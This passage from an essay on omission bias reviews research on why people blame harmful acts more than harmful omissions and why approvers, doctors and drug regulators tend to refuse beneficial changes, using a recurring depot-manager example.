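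An omission can also be harder to prove. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, give the example of an air traffic controller who fails to warn a pilot about a collision. She may have chosen to say nothing or been unconscious, while a controller who gives a false all-clear leaves a recording. They report that in other experiments by DeScioli and colleagues, the difference in condemnation between acts and omissions shrank substantially when the omission left evidence. A logged rejection with a name and a reason is such evidence.

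Handfield and colleagues then looked at what people do when they can see both kinds of harm at once. In their main experiment, 210 people played in groups of five for real money. In one version, one player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could each press a green button to restore the victim's money for 40 units, shared if both pressed. If the victim lost money, a bystander could propose fines for the player who pressed red and the players who had not pressed green, and the victim could accept or refuse the proposal. In the other version, two players had red buttons and one had a green button, so fining the person who failed to help was cheaper than fining the people who did the damage.

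In both versions, the bystanders were more likely to fine only the people who had pressed red (11% to 15% of rounds) than only those who had failed to press green (5%). But they proposed fining both in about 35% of rounds, and fined nobody in the rest. Of the 110 people who ever proposed a fine after seeing both kinds of harm, 86 (78%) proposed at least one for an omission. Making it cheaper to fine omissions changed the amounts only a little.

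People's sense of fairness seems to matter more than the cost. About half of the players thought it fairer to fine the harmful act, 30% thought fining either was equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to fine the omission. Those who saw no difference in fairness fined the two more equally. Players were surveyed after the game, so some may have adjusted their principles to fit what they had just done. In a smaller experiment with 138 people, players again fined acts more and rated them as more of a cause of the loss. The researchers found no reliable link between the causation ratings and the fines, but with only 23 groups they could easily have missed one.

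Of these cases, the players with green buttons are the most like an approver. Everyone in the game knew that these players could have prevented the loss and that the button made it their job to decide, which may be why so many others held them to account. A recognised role can reduce the difference between blame for acts and blame for omissions, as it does for some doctors. The depot manager has such a role, but her refusals are not as visible as the green buttons were.

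### Whether the asymmetry is an error

If acts really are worse than equally harmful omissions, then John's judges are right and so, perhaps, is an approver with a λ above 1. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues that the difference is an error whenever the intentions and expected consequences are the same. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral norm is a standard that people urge on each other, so anyone who endorses one needs a reason to want others to follow it.
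2. The only reasons available are people's goals, both their own and those of people they care about. Moral convictions that they already hold don't count, because those convictions are what the argument is testing.
3. A norm against both harmful acts and harmful omissions would lead others to help a person whenever not helping would do more harm overall, counting the helper's effort and regret. A norm against harmful acts alone would not.
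4. The broader norm therefore serves people's goals better, and there is no other reason to prefer the narrower one.

Baron applies the Golden Rule to a girl who is half as likely to die from a vaccine as from the disease it prevents. She wants to live, so she has reason to want other people to follow a norm that gets her vaccinated. If a doctor withholds the vaccine because he would hate to cause a death, she faces twice the risk of dying. Baron reports that when researchers put this argument to participants in the vaccine experiments, the bias largely disappeared.

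He thinks the contrary intuition comes from stretching a good rule too far. Harmful acts are usually more deliberate than harmful omissions, so people learn to condemn them more and keep doing so even when the intentions are equal. He allows one exception, for people who care about the difference for its own sake. If most patients in some condition would want treatment withheld but would not want to be killed, a doctor who doesn't know a particular patient's wishes has a reason to treat withholding treatment and killing differently. Spranca and colleagues were more cautious. They accepted that people might make better judgements overall by always respecting the distinction, though they could not think of a plausible reason why.

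Many philosophers think there is a real difference between doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot bases the difference on negative rights, which protect people from interference, and positive rights, which entitle them to help. She holds that negative rights are generally stronger, so pushing a man under water is harder to justify than not throwing him a rope.

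Warren Quinn offers a reason why they should be stronger. If others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, then the balance of gains and losses settles what may happen to his body, whatever he wishes. Quinn concludes that the man's body would really belong to the community, to use as it thought best. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that people need some protected rights, which might cover just the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to complete the argument with the idea of imposition. For a body to belong to someone, others must not intrude on it by harming it, and they must not be able to demand its use whenever they need help. The first condition forbids doing harm, and the second sometimes permits allowing it. One review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that her theory seems unable to account for some clear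 cases of doing harm.

Quinn and Woollard would reject Baron's second premise because they hold that a person's authority over their own body is a reason in itself, whether or not respecting it generally helps people achieve their goals. Baron rejects intuitions about cases as evidence, since he thinks those intuitions are the mistake. This objection is a problem for Foot, who relies heavily on cases, but less of a problem for Quinn, who argues from what it would take for a body to be someone's own.

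The philosophers' distinction does not clearly support the people who judged John. Quinn claims that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, not that it is more blameworthy when neither is justified. He compares this to the police, who may enter a home on weaker grounds than a neighbour may, although an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. John has no justification for speaking or for keeping quiet, so on Quinn's view the two could be equally bad. James Rachels made a similar point by comparing a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with another who plans to, but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor can matter in some pairs of cases without mattering in all of them.

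The distinction also doesn't fix a value for λ. Many philosophers think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which would mean a λ below 5. Frances Kamm points out that nobody should divert it from five people towards another five, so λ must also be above 1. But Kamm also describes a driver who is taking five people to hospital for an antidote and must not run over a healthy man blocking the road, even to get there in time. That would need a λ of at least 5. A single multiplier is a convenient way to describe how an approver behaves, but it can't express what Foot and Quinn believe.

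There is also some doubt about whether an approver does harm or allows it. Foot counts removing a barrier to a harmful process already under way as allowing harm, while Quinn counts it as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put it in a category between the two. If an approval step is the only thing holding back a process someone else has started, saying yes looks like removing a barrier. The depot manager's signature looks more like starting the process, because no truck heads for the loading bay until she signs.

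An approver who gives extra weight to every harm that an action causes, however remote, would approve nothing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything a person does might lead to harm in the distant future, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to tell everyone to do as little as possible. Unforeseeable benefits may be just as likely, but they answer that doing good has no special weight to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). At a λ of 2, adding 20 days of unforeseeable benefit and 20 days of unforeseeable harm to the depot plan would raise B by 20 and λH by 40.

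Charlotte Unruh's solution is to require extra justification for an action only if, judged beforehand, it raises somebody's risk. If this is right, the two sides can agree about many plans. If the depot's packers rotate between the crossing and the loading bay, the new route makes each of them safer, as the vaccine does the girl, and neither Baron nor Unruh would see a reason to refuse it. If the same people always work at the loading bay, Baron would still approve the route, but Quinn would want to know whether they had agreed to it.

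## Investors, goalkeepers and the regret people expect to feel

Paul owns shares in company A. During the year he thinks about switching to company B but decides against it, and he then finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A, and he finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept his shares in company B. Who feels more regret?

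Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this problem in 1982. Both men end the year holding company A, $1,200 short of what they could have had, but Feldman (2019) reports in *What is normal?* that 92% of 138 people chose George. This is the classic demonstration of the action effect. If the effect applied to approvers, a manager who signed a plan that went wrong would expect to feel worse than one who refused a plan that would have worked. Rejecting would then protect her from her own regret as well as from other people's blame.

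Baron and Ritov gave a similar problem to 62 students in Israel. Two shareholders had each made 6,000 shekels but could have made 10,000, one having switched shares and the other having kept them. Forty-two students (68%) expected the one who had done nothing to feel better, and 19 chose the one who had switched. When both shareholders had lost money and could have lost less, 42 students again chose the one who had done nothing. When both had ended up with the better of the two results, a small majority expected the one who had switched to feel better, but the difference could easily have been chance. People who judged Sam the mechanic showed the same asymmetry. They reliably blamed him more for acting but did not reliably give him more credit for it.

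### Why George's loss is easier to undo

Kahneman and Dale Miller explained the action effect in 1986 with norm theory. People react more strongly to a bad outcome when its cause was abnormal, because they can easily picture the normal thing happening instead. To picture avoiding his loss, George only has to imagine that he left his shares alone, while Paul has to imagine doing something he never did, which is harder.

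In another of Kahneman and Miller's problems, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift and is robbed. Both men acted, so the difference between acting and not acting can't explain why 88% of people expected Jones to feel more regret. Jones, unlike Smith, had departed from his habits. But 77% thought others would criticise Smith more, so regret and blame can fall on different people. An approver who rarely signs anything may feel worse about a plan that goes wrong than a colleague who signs everything, although the colleague will probably hear more criticism.

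Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained, in their norm theory, why doing nothing should be the normal choice. If inaction is normal only in some circumstances, the action effect should weaken or reverse in others.

### When doing nothing feels worse

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested this with a story about two football coaches. Both have just lost a match 4–0. For the next match, Steenland brings in three new players and Straathof keeps the same team. Both lose again, 3–0. Some participants instead read that the coaches had won their previous match 4–0, and others read nothing about it. The table combines three experiments, with 130 people in each row.

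| Previous match | Expected more regret from the coach who changed his team | Expected more regret from the coach who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Won 4–0 | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost 4–0 | 31% | 69% |

In one of these experiments, 75 students also rated how responsible each coach was for the second defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss they gave Straathof 5.2 and Steenland 3.2. These ratings accounted for the whole effect of the previous result on regret. They explain the ordinary action effect less well, because when the story left out the previous match, students held the coaches equally responsible (4.0 each) but still expected somewhat more regret from the one who had acted. Students rated responsibility just before regret, so some may simply have kept their answers consistent.

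In another experiment with 100 students, the earlier defeat came in a tournament, against either another amateur team or a professional team from the top Dutch league. After a defeat by amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing. After a defeat by professionals, only 27 of 50 did. Losing to professionals doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with an amateur team. Similarly, an accident at the depot's old crossing should increase the regret people expect from refusing the new route if the driver could not see round a corner, but not if he was drunk.

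Professional goalkeepers facing a penalty make their choice with real money at stake. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre at about the moment the kicker picks a direction. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalties from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 18 times (6%). They stopped 6 of those 18 kicks (33%) and 36 of the 268 (13%) for which they dived.

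Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory. Diving is normal, so a goalkeeper who dives the wrong way can tell himself that he did his best and was unlucky, while one who lets in a goal standing still seems to have done nothing. They surveyed 32 of the best professional goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 thought diving was more normal than staying in the centre. When asked how bad they would feel about a goal after diving left, diving right or staying, 17 gave all three the same rating, usually the maximum. Of the other 15, 11 expected to feel worse after staying and 4 after diving. These answers fit the explanation, but 15 people are too few to settle it.

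The mistake is probably smaller than the figures of 33% and 13% suggest. When goalkeepers stayed, 10 of the 18 kicks (56%) went to the centre, compared with 27% when they dived. The goalkeepers who stayed may have been lucky, or something in the kicker's run-up may have given the direction away. A goalkeeper who always stayed would face a central kick about 29% of the time. If he stopped 60% of those, as the goalkeepers who stayed did, he would stop about 17% of all penalties. The same calculation gives about 12% for always diving left and 11% for always diving right. Staying is still better, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 20, and the 60% estimate is based on ten kicks. The advantage would not last either, because, as Bar-Eli and colleagues accept, kickers would aim for the sides if goalkeepers always stayed.

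Goalkeepers may also know what they are doing. According to Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers*, players behave quite rationally when they try to avoid reproach as well as failure. The penalty data can't separate this blame avoidance from regret. Avoiding blame is rational only for the player, since his team would rather he stopped more penalties. An approver who gives the answer she can best defend is in a similar position, except that the packers bear the consequences.

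Norms of this kind can sustain themselves. Goalkeepers who dive to avoid regret make diving more normal, so the next goalkeeper who stands still and concedes a goal will regret it more. A panel whose members nearly always refuse could keep refusing for the same reason, even if none of them thinks refusing is usually right.

The largest body of evidence is on vaccination, and it conflicts with the findings on the imaginary flu. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. People who expected to regret not doing something, such as having a vaccination or a cancer screening, were more likely to do it (r = 0.29). Those who expected to regret doing it were less likely to (r = −0.28). These correlations are modest, each accounting for about 8% of the differences in behaviour, but the correlations with intentions were stronger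 (0.52 and −0.45).

Ten of the studies measured both kinds of regret, and all ten were about vaccination. In nine of them people expected more regret from not vaccinating, and the average gap was large (d = 1.11). Brewer and colleagues think this is because a person who skips a recommended vaccine defies medical advice and so has more to blame himself for. Nobody in the flu story recommended the vaccine, so a parent whose child died after being vaccinated would have had no doctor's advice to point to.

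Most of these studies only compared people's feelings with their behaviour, so some participants may have expected to regret whatever they had already decided against. Studies that measured expected regret first and behaviour later found associations at least as strong, so this is less likely to explain the whole association.

In Jamison and colleagues' replication of the tennis story, participants expected slightly more regret from the person who did nothing (d between 0.19 and 0.26), which is harder to explain. A norm that John should warn Ivan wouldn't account for it, because recommending the dressing breaks that norm more blatantly. A better explanation may be that people don't expect a man who deliberately makes his rival ill to feel sorry about it. In the same study, the more participants thought that somebody had meant and caused the harm, the less regret they expected from him. Approvers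 rarely have such motives, so the result probably has little bearing on them.

### Regret over the unexpected choice

The studies of coaches, goalkeepers and vaccines differ in many ways besides which choice is normal. Feldman and Albarracín, in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, kept the story the same and changed only the norm. In their version, Paul and George were stock traders whose choices had each cost their firm a gain of $1,000,000. Among 76 participants, 88% expected George, who had switched, to feel more regret than Paul if the firm valued caution, 56% if it valued action, and 72% if the story did not describe the firm's values.

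In a second experiment, with 154 participants, the norm was the behaviour of the traders' colleagues, and the corresponding figures were 87%, 48% and 71%. Telling some participants that each trader had decided by tossing a coin made no reliable difference. In a fourth experiment, with 329 participants, Paul and George were cousins whose family would see their results but never learn who had switched. The family's norms still changed the regret that participants expected, so fear of disapproval can't be the whole explanation.

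A norm of acting cancelled the action effect in the results that Feldman and Albarracín describe as reversals. One of those results, 48%, is about an even split. In their third experiment, people imagined making the choice themselves in a society that valued action, and they expected only marginally more regret from doing nothing (p = 0.098).

A full reversal seems to need more than one norm. Feldman separates three kinds: what the person has usually done, what the role or situation calls for, and what people around them generally do. Across four experiments, each kind changed expected regret by itself (d between 0.51 and 0.85), and together they had a much larger effect (d = 2.75). For example, when coaches had just lost and lived in a society that valued action, participants expected more regret from the coach who left his team unchanged.

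*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) gives a related account, decision justification theory, which divides regret into two parts. One comes from comparing the outcome with what another choice would have brought, and the other is self-blame for choosing badly. Paul and George are equally far from the better outcome, so any difference in their regret must come from self-blame. On this account, people expect George to blame himself because the story gives him no good reason to switch. Likewise, Straathof has no good reason to keep his team unchanged after losing 4–0.

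The evidence that justification affects regret is mixed. In the experiment with the cousins, the family's norms changed how much regret participants expected but not how well justified they thought each decision was. The two theories usually agree about an approver, because the normal answer also tends to be easier to defend. They differ when an approver breaks with custom for an excellent reason and gets a bad result by chance. Connolly and Zeelenberg would expect her to be sorry about the result without blaming herself much, whereas norm theory implies that she will keep imagining the usual answer.

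Changing the regret people expect also doesn't guarantee a change in what they choose. Feldman and Albarracín note that researchers on both sides of the vaccination dispute changed what was normal in their stories and found that this made little difference to the bias.

### Which answer an approver would regret

Anticipated regret should push an approver towards whichever answer, approval or rejection, is expected and easily defended. The record of past decisions is a better guide to which answer that is than her job title. If an office approves 19 out of 20 applications of some kind, an official who turns one down departs from the norm. So does an approver who usually says yes and rejects an application.

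Recent events can change which choice people expect to regret. An approver who refuses to change existing arrangements after a failure is like Straathof fielding the same team. But if the failure came from a plan that she approved, the equivalent is signing another one like it, and refusing becomes the obvious correction. A standing recommendation to approve also gives her cover, as medical advice does for a parent who vaccinates. Where a refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs only initials, the organisation is treating approval as normal.

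An official policy is weaker evidence than any of these. Feldman and Albarracín told some participants that the traders' firm had "a clear preference for action over inaction", but 48% of them still thought the firm would consider the man who hadn't switched the better broker. Participants' own impressions of the norm predicted their answers about regret much better than the description they had read. Of those who thought the firm favoured not switching, 87% expected more regret from George, compared with 35% of those who thought it favoured switching. An organisation that wants to know which answer its approvers think is normal should therefore ask them what most of their colleagues would do with a typical plan.

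Suppose the depot has used the old crossing for ten years, the manager has never changed a route and there have been no recent accidents. The depot's custom, her habits and the situation all make refusing a new route normal. If drivers then hit three packers in a month because they can't see round the corner, the situation favours the new route, though her habits still favour the old one.

Refusal also has an advantage unrelated to norms, because the manager will rarely learn what was lost by refusing, whereas Paul and George can both look up what they missed.

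Regret enters the approval rule as a personal term, equal to the regret the manager expects from approving minus the regret she expects from refusing. Suppose she would feel regret equivalent to 20 days of injury if harm followed the less expected answer and 10 if it followed the expected one, and she has a 50% chance of learning about either kind of mistake. Where refusing is the norm, the term is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10, or 5 days, so she turns down the new route, which saves only 3. Where approving is the norm, the term is −5 and she accepts it. But if she has only a 5% chance of learning that a refusal was a mistake, the term becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 4, and she refuses even though approving is the norm.

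Some lotteries use the same effect by telling people whether they would have won even if they never entered, which gives them a reason to enter. Brewer and colleagues report that employers have used variants to encourage staff to complete health risk assessments. Similarly, if another depot opened a route like the one the manager had refused, her own depot could send her the other depot's accident figures. If this raised her chance of learning about a mistaken refusal from 5% to 20%, the term would fall to 1 day and she would approve the route.

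## People playing the part of a medical director or a drug regulator

In Feldman's experiments, the regret people expected depended partly on what their role called for. Approvers always decide in a role, they decide for other people, and they often have to justify their decisions afterwards. Two experiments that varied these conditions seem to have conflicting results. People who imagined being a doctor or a medical director were more willing than patients to accept a dangerous vaccine, but people who felt accountable for their decision were especially unwilling to accept a dangerous new drug.

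### Choosing for somebody else

In *A matter of perspective* (2006), Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues asked 2,399 people recruited online to imagine a deadly flu. Without a vaccine, a person had a 10% chance of dying. The vaccine protected completely against the flu but had a 5% chance of killing the person who took it. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four roles: a patient, a parent deciding for a child, a physician treating one patient, or a medical director writing guidelines for many. Participants also read about a slow-growing cancer, with chemotherapy in place of the vaccine and the same two risks.

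| Role | Chose or recommended the vaccine | Chose or recommended chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent | 57% | 72% |
| Physician | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director | 63% | 68% |

Both treatments halve the risk of death, so refusing one implies a λ above 2 if we ignore the personal term. In the flu story, 52% of the patients refused, but only 27% of the physicians did. The figure for parents was 43%, somewhat above the 34% of Baron and Ritov's passers-by who would probably have refused a vaccine that also halved their child's risk. Both risks in that story were a hundred times smaller, however.

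According to Patient Care's *Making Theoretical Avian Flu Vaccine Choices*, the researchers warned that people may not take hypothetical online questions seriously, which could inflate the overall preference for doing nothing. The differences between the four roles are more trustworthy, since careless answers should have been about equally common in each.

The difference doesn't seem to arise because doctors can look at the numbers more calmly than patients. Participants in the responsible roles reported stronger emotional reactions than the patients did, and people with stronger reactions were more likely to choose treatment, whatever their role (the odds rose by about 15% for each point on the emotion scale). Parents, who are hardly detached, were the most in favor of chemotherapy.

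Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues think that certain roles encourage people to look at the "big picture". Another explanation, from norm theory, is that people expect doctors to treat the sick, so a doctor who does nothing and loses the patient is like Straathof, the coach who kept his losing team unchanged. If so, playing a role raises acceptance only when the role calls for action, and people playing a safety inspector or a planning officer might show no such increase.

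Real doctors show a similar gap. Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices* describes a study in which physicians considered a treatment for a dangerous infection. It would halve the rate of adverse events but kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyse 4%. Of the physicians who imagined being infected themselves, 62.9% declined the treatment, while 48.5% of those who imagined an infected patient advised against it. The researchers caution that doctors do not always decide better for others than for themselves. It is hard to say which answer was better here, because that depends on how bad paralysis is compared with the infection.

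### One patient or a thousand

The medical director is the closest of the four roles to an approver. In the flu story, directors accepted the vaccine less often than physicians did (63% against 73%), a statistically significant gap. This may be because a physician who vaccinates one patient has a 95% chance of doing no harm, whereas a director whose guideline covers a thousand patients should expect to cause about 50 deaths. But the gap disappeared in the cancer story, where the same reasoning applies.

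Studies designed to compare decisions for one person with decisions for many have mostly found no difference, though there was reason to expect one. The economist Paul Samuelson had a colleague who would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would accept a hundred such bets, because the wins would almost certainly outweigh the losses. By the same logic, a medical director deciding for many patients should like a risky but beneficial treatment more than a physician deciding for one.

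In *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?* (2006), DeKay, Hershey and colleagues gave 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates ten cards, nine describing flu vaccines and one describing no vaccine. Some participants ranked the cards for an individual patient and others for a thousand patients. "No flu shot" had an average rank of 8.39 for the individual and 8.18 for the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The residents and medical students ranked it much as the undergraduates did. The undergraduates had expected vaccination to look better when they thought about a thousand patients, but their rankings did not show this.

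Similarly, Hux and colleagues had found earlier that physicians were as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline. Redelmeier and Tversky reported in 1990 that students were more willing to give a risky treatment to one woman than to many, the opposite of what Samuelson's bets would suggest, but a later study with a large enough sample did not replicate this. DeKay and colleagues suggest that many people won't add up outcomes across patients the way they add up money won and lost, because one patient's recovery does not compensate another for a reaction to the vaccine.

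The card rankings also give an estimate of λ for people deciding on behalf of others. A reaction to the vaccine was twice as bad as the flu, so causing a reaction in someone who would otherwise have caught the flu did as much harm as keeping that person healthy did good. In their rankings, participants gave the harm about 1.57 times the weight of the good. This is between the λ of roughly 1.1 for the median passer-by and the λ of 2 for the reluctant participants in the flu experiments.

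The figure of 1.57 predicts which vaccine people would turn down. Compared with no vaccination, the worst vaccine in the pack prevented illness in 200 more people per thousand and caused a reaction in 150. Multiplying 150 by 1.57 gives about 236, which is more than 200, so a typical participant should have preferred no vaccine. On average they did, although the card listed a better average quality of life with the vaccine. Another vaccine also prevented illness in 200 people but caused a reaction in only 100, which counts as 157, and participants ranked it above no vaccine. A general dislike of risk would produce a similar pattern, so 1.57 may overstate how much people minded causing the harm.

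### A drug that is not yet on sale

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied the drug's expected side effects and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

Participants accepted the drug more readily when its risks were lower and its benefits greater. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision and to pass it to someone else if a new drug posed a moderate or high risk, even though the drug would prevent many more deaths than it caused.

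People who were held accountable were also more likely to think in what psychologists call an integratively complex way, meaning that they recognised several sides of a question and worked out how those sides were related. They thought more about the decision, but they also wanted somebody else to make it. Delay can also do harm. If the depot's injury figures are for a year, a manager who spends six months weighing up the new route leaves her packers with an extra day and a half of injury.

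A λ above 1 would produce the difference between new and existing drugs, because the harm that counts as caused is different in each case. Suppose a drug saves 300 people a year and kills 200, and the approver has a λ of 2. If the drug is new, she refuses it, because approving it would prevent 300 deaths and cause 200, which count as 400. If it is already on sale, she leaves it there, because withdrawing it would prevent 200 deaths and cause 300, which count as 600. She would also leave a drug on sale if it saved 200 people a year and killed 300, because withdrawing it would prevent 300 deaths and cause 200, which count as 400.

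Participants may have trusted the existing drug for the more ordinary reason that someone must have approved it and doctors have been watching its effects. Tetlock and Boettger fixed the risks in the story, but Baron and Ritov's participants did not always believe the flu forecast they were given, and these participants may likewise have adjusted the figures.

That explanation works less well for the effect of accountability, because a drug's safety record does not depend on who has to answer for the decision. Tetlock and Boettger propose that loss aversion and blame avoidance strengthen each other. A change to the status quo imposes losses on identifiable people, such as patients who suffer side effects. The decision-maker feels those losses more than the gains and expects the people harmed to complain.

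In the approval rule, loss aversion raises λ, blame raises the personal term, and the two effects add up. Tetlock and Boettger's account implies that loss aversion can also raise the penalty b, because a public that weighs losses more heavily than gains will punish a harmful approval more severely. Reducing the approver's own loss aversion would then leave part of the problem in place, because she would still face the public's. Viscusi and Zeckhauser similarly argue that the FDA puts too much weight on errors of commission and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse.

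Tetlock and Boettger were reluctant to call the behaviour a bias, because choices that seem irrational in one ethical or political framework can seem reasonable in another. An official who counts only lives should approve the drug, but one who thinks that people harmed by a public decision are owed a justification they could accept has a reason to hesitate. So does an official who fears that a scandal would make patients distrust good drugs too. These arguments justify refusing the drug better than they justify passing the decision on, which only gives someone else the same problem. They also don't explain why officials should care more about these concerns when they expect to be questioned.

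### What having to justify a decision does to it

Organisations often respond to bad decisions by holding people accountable for them. Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed the research in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* and proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

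According to Tetlock, accountability helps when people learn before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done. Since they can't guess what the audience wants to hear, they try to anticipate every objection a reasonable person might raise. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

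When people do know what the audience thinks, many of them agree with it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, call this a low-effort strategy and predict it for people who know the audience's views and have made no earlier commitment. A depot manager who answers to a director will find reasons to refuse the new route if the director hates disruption, or to approve it if the director wants faster deliveries.

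People who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to defend it. Tetlock calls this post-decisional bolstering, and says they then put most of their effort into working out why they were right and their critics wrong. This complicates reviewing refusals as carefully as accidents, which made the depot manager impartial in the earlier calculation. If the review comes a year after she turned the route down, it might mainly give her a better argument for the refusal, and she would be less likely to approve the route the next time somebody proposed it. Asking for her reasons before she decides avoids this.

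Thinking harder can even make judgments worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had people make predictions from useful evidence, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. Irrelevant details tend to make predictions less extreme, a mistake known as the dilution effect, and accountable people made it more than others did. They were apparently trying to take everything into account, including the useless details. An accountable approver might similarly judge a strong case for a plan to be middling if the proposal is full of padding.

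What people have to answer for also matters. Under outcome accountability, they are judged on how a decision turned out, and under process accountability, on how they reached it. Researchers had generally warned against judging people by outcomes, but many of the experiments behind this warning were short and used tasks with known right answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) tested both kinds, and a mixture of the two, with thousands of people in a ten-month forecasting tournament on world politics. The tournament included up to 137 questions, and forecasters could update their answers as events unfolded. Outcome accountability had long-term benefits for accuracy.

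Every question in the tournament eventually had an answer, so forecasters found out when they had wrongly predicted that something would happen and when they had wrongly predicted that it would not. An approver mostly sees the outcomes of what she approved, so she rarely learns when a refusal was a mistake. Judging the depot manager by accidents that she can be shown to have caused would teach her to refuse more, however long it went on.

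Process accountability treats approvals and refusals more evenly. Suppose the depot reviews one decision in twenty, whether approval or refusal, before anyone knows the result, and penalises poor reasoning equally. This too brings the personal term to zero, and the new route passes. Reviewers might still admire the wrong things. In the drug experiment, the accountable participants' reasoning was more complex, so a reviewer grading it might have given them high marks for holding back a drug that saved lives.

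### Why the two experiments came out differently

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found that people deciding for others were less reluctant than people deciding for themselves, though more than a quarter of the physicians still refused a vaccine that would have halved the patient's risk. Tetlock and Boettger compared people who felt accountable with people who did not, and old drugs with new ones. An approver could easily be less reluctant than a patient but more reluctant than she would be if she were not accountable for her decisions.

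The participants playing physicians and directors took on the responsibility of a role without its penalties, since no patient's family would sue them and no newspaper would print their names. Their answers therefore probably reflect λ more than the personal term. Real doctors do face penalties, but these need not make them more reluctant to act, because defensive medicine often means extra treatment.

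The flu story also gave participants only two choices, the vaccine or no vaccine. In the drug experiment, they could show a wish to delay the decision or hand it to somebody else, and the accountable ones did. Some of the 73% who recommended the vaccine when playing a physician might have preferred to refer the patient to a specialist, had that been an option. Most real approvers can ask for more information, so forced choices may make people look more decisive than they would be at work.

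The people at risk also differed. A physician who recommends the vaccine exposes a patient to a 5% risk to spare the same patient a 10% risk. A new drug harms particular people, who may not be the ones it saves, and Tetlock and Boettger's explanation depends on those victims being identifiable. The depot plan is closer to the drug in this respect, at least if the same packers always work at the loading bay.

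With so many differences, the experiments can't show how much each one matters. They make it unlikely that deciding for others is enough by itself to make people refuse beneficial plans. Accountability is a more likely cause, because Tetlock and Boettger varied it directly, though only in a hypothetical case and for one kind of product.

A cleaner test would use the flu vaccine throughout and make everyone a medical director. Half would be told they must explain their guideline to the families of anyone who died after following it, and the other half to the families of everyone who died, vaccinated or not. If directors are reluctant because they want to avoid blame, acceptance should fall below 63% in the first group and recover in the second. If it stayed at 63% in both, the reluctance would have more to do with the directors' own view of causing harm, and changing who they answer to would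 do little to reduce it.

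## Drug regulators and the vaccine suspensions of 2021

Real drug regulators, unlike Tetlock and Boettger's participants, work under scrutiny from the press and politicians. Critics have argued for half a century that this scrutiny makes the FDA too cautious, because the deaths of patients waiting for a drug are hard to see. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these deaths "an invisible graveyard" in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015).

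If the critics are right, regulators will tend to be slow to approve a drug and quick to suspend one already in use. In March 2021 many European countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, against the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO).

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative, and companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 news broke that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with them abroad, but few in the United States, and Kelsey received a medal from the President. The public could see what her refusal had prevented because other countries had allowed the drug.

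Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from a free-market campaign group, points out that thalidomide's problem was safety, and that the old law had been enough to keep it off the market. The new law also kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it. Previously, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected, so a reviewer who did nothing let it through. The average review grew from seven months to thirty between 1962 and 1967.

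Omission bias predicts longer reviews, since refusing no longer required an act. But reviewers also had more evidence to read and a recent disaster to think about, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the change in default.

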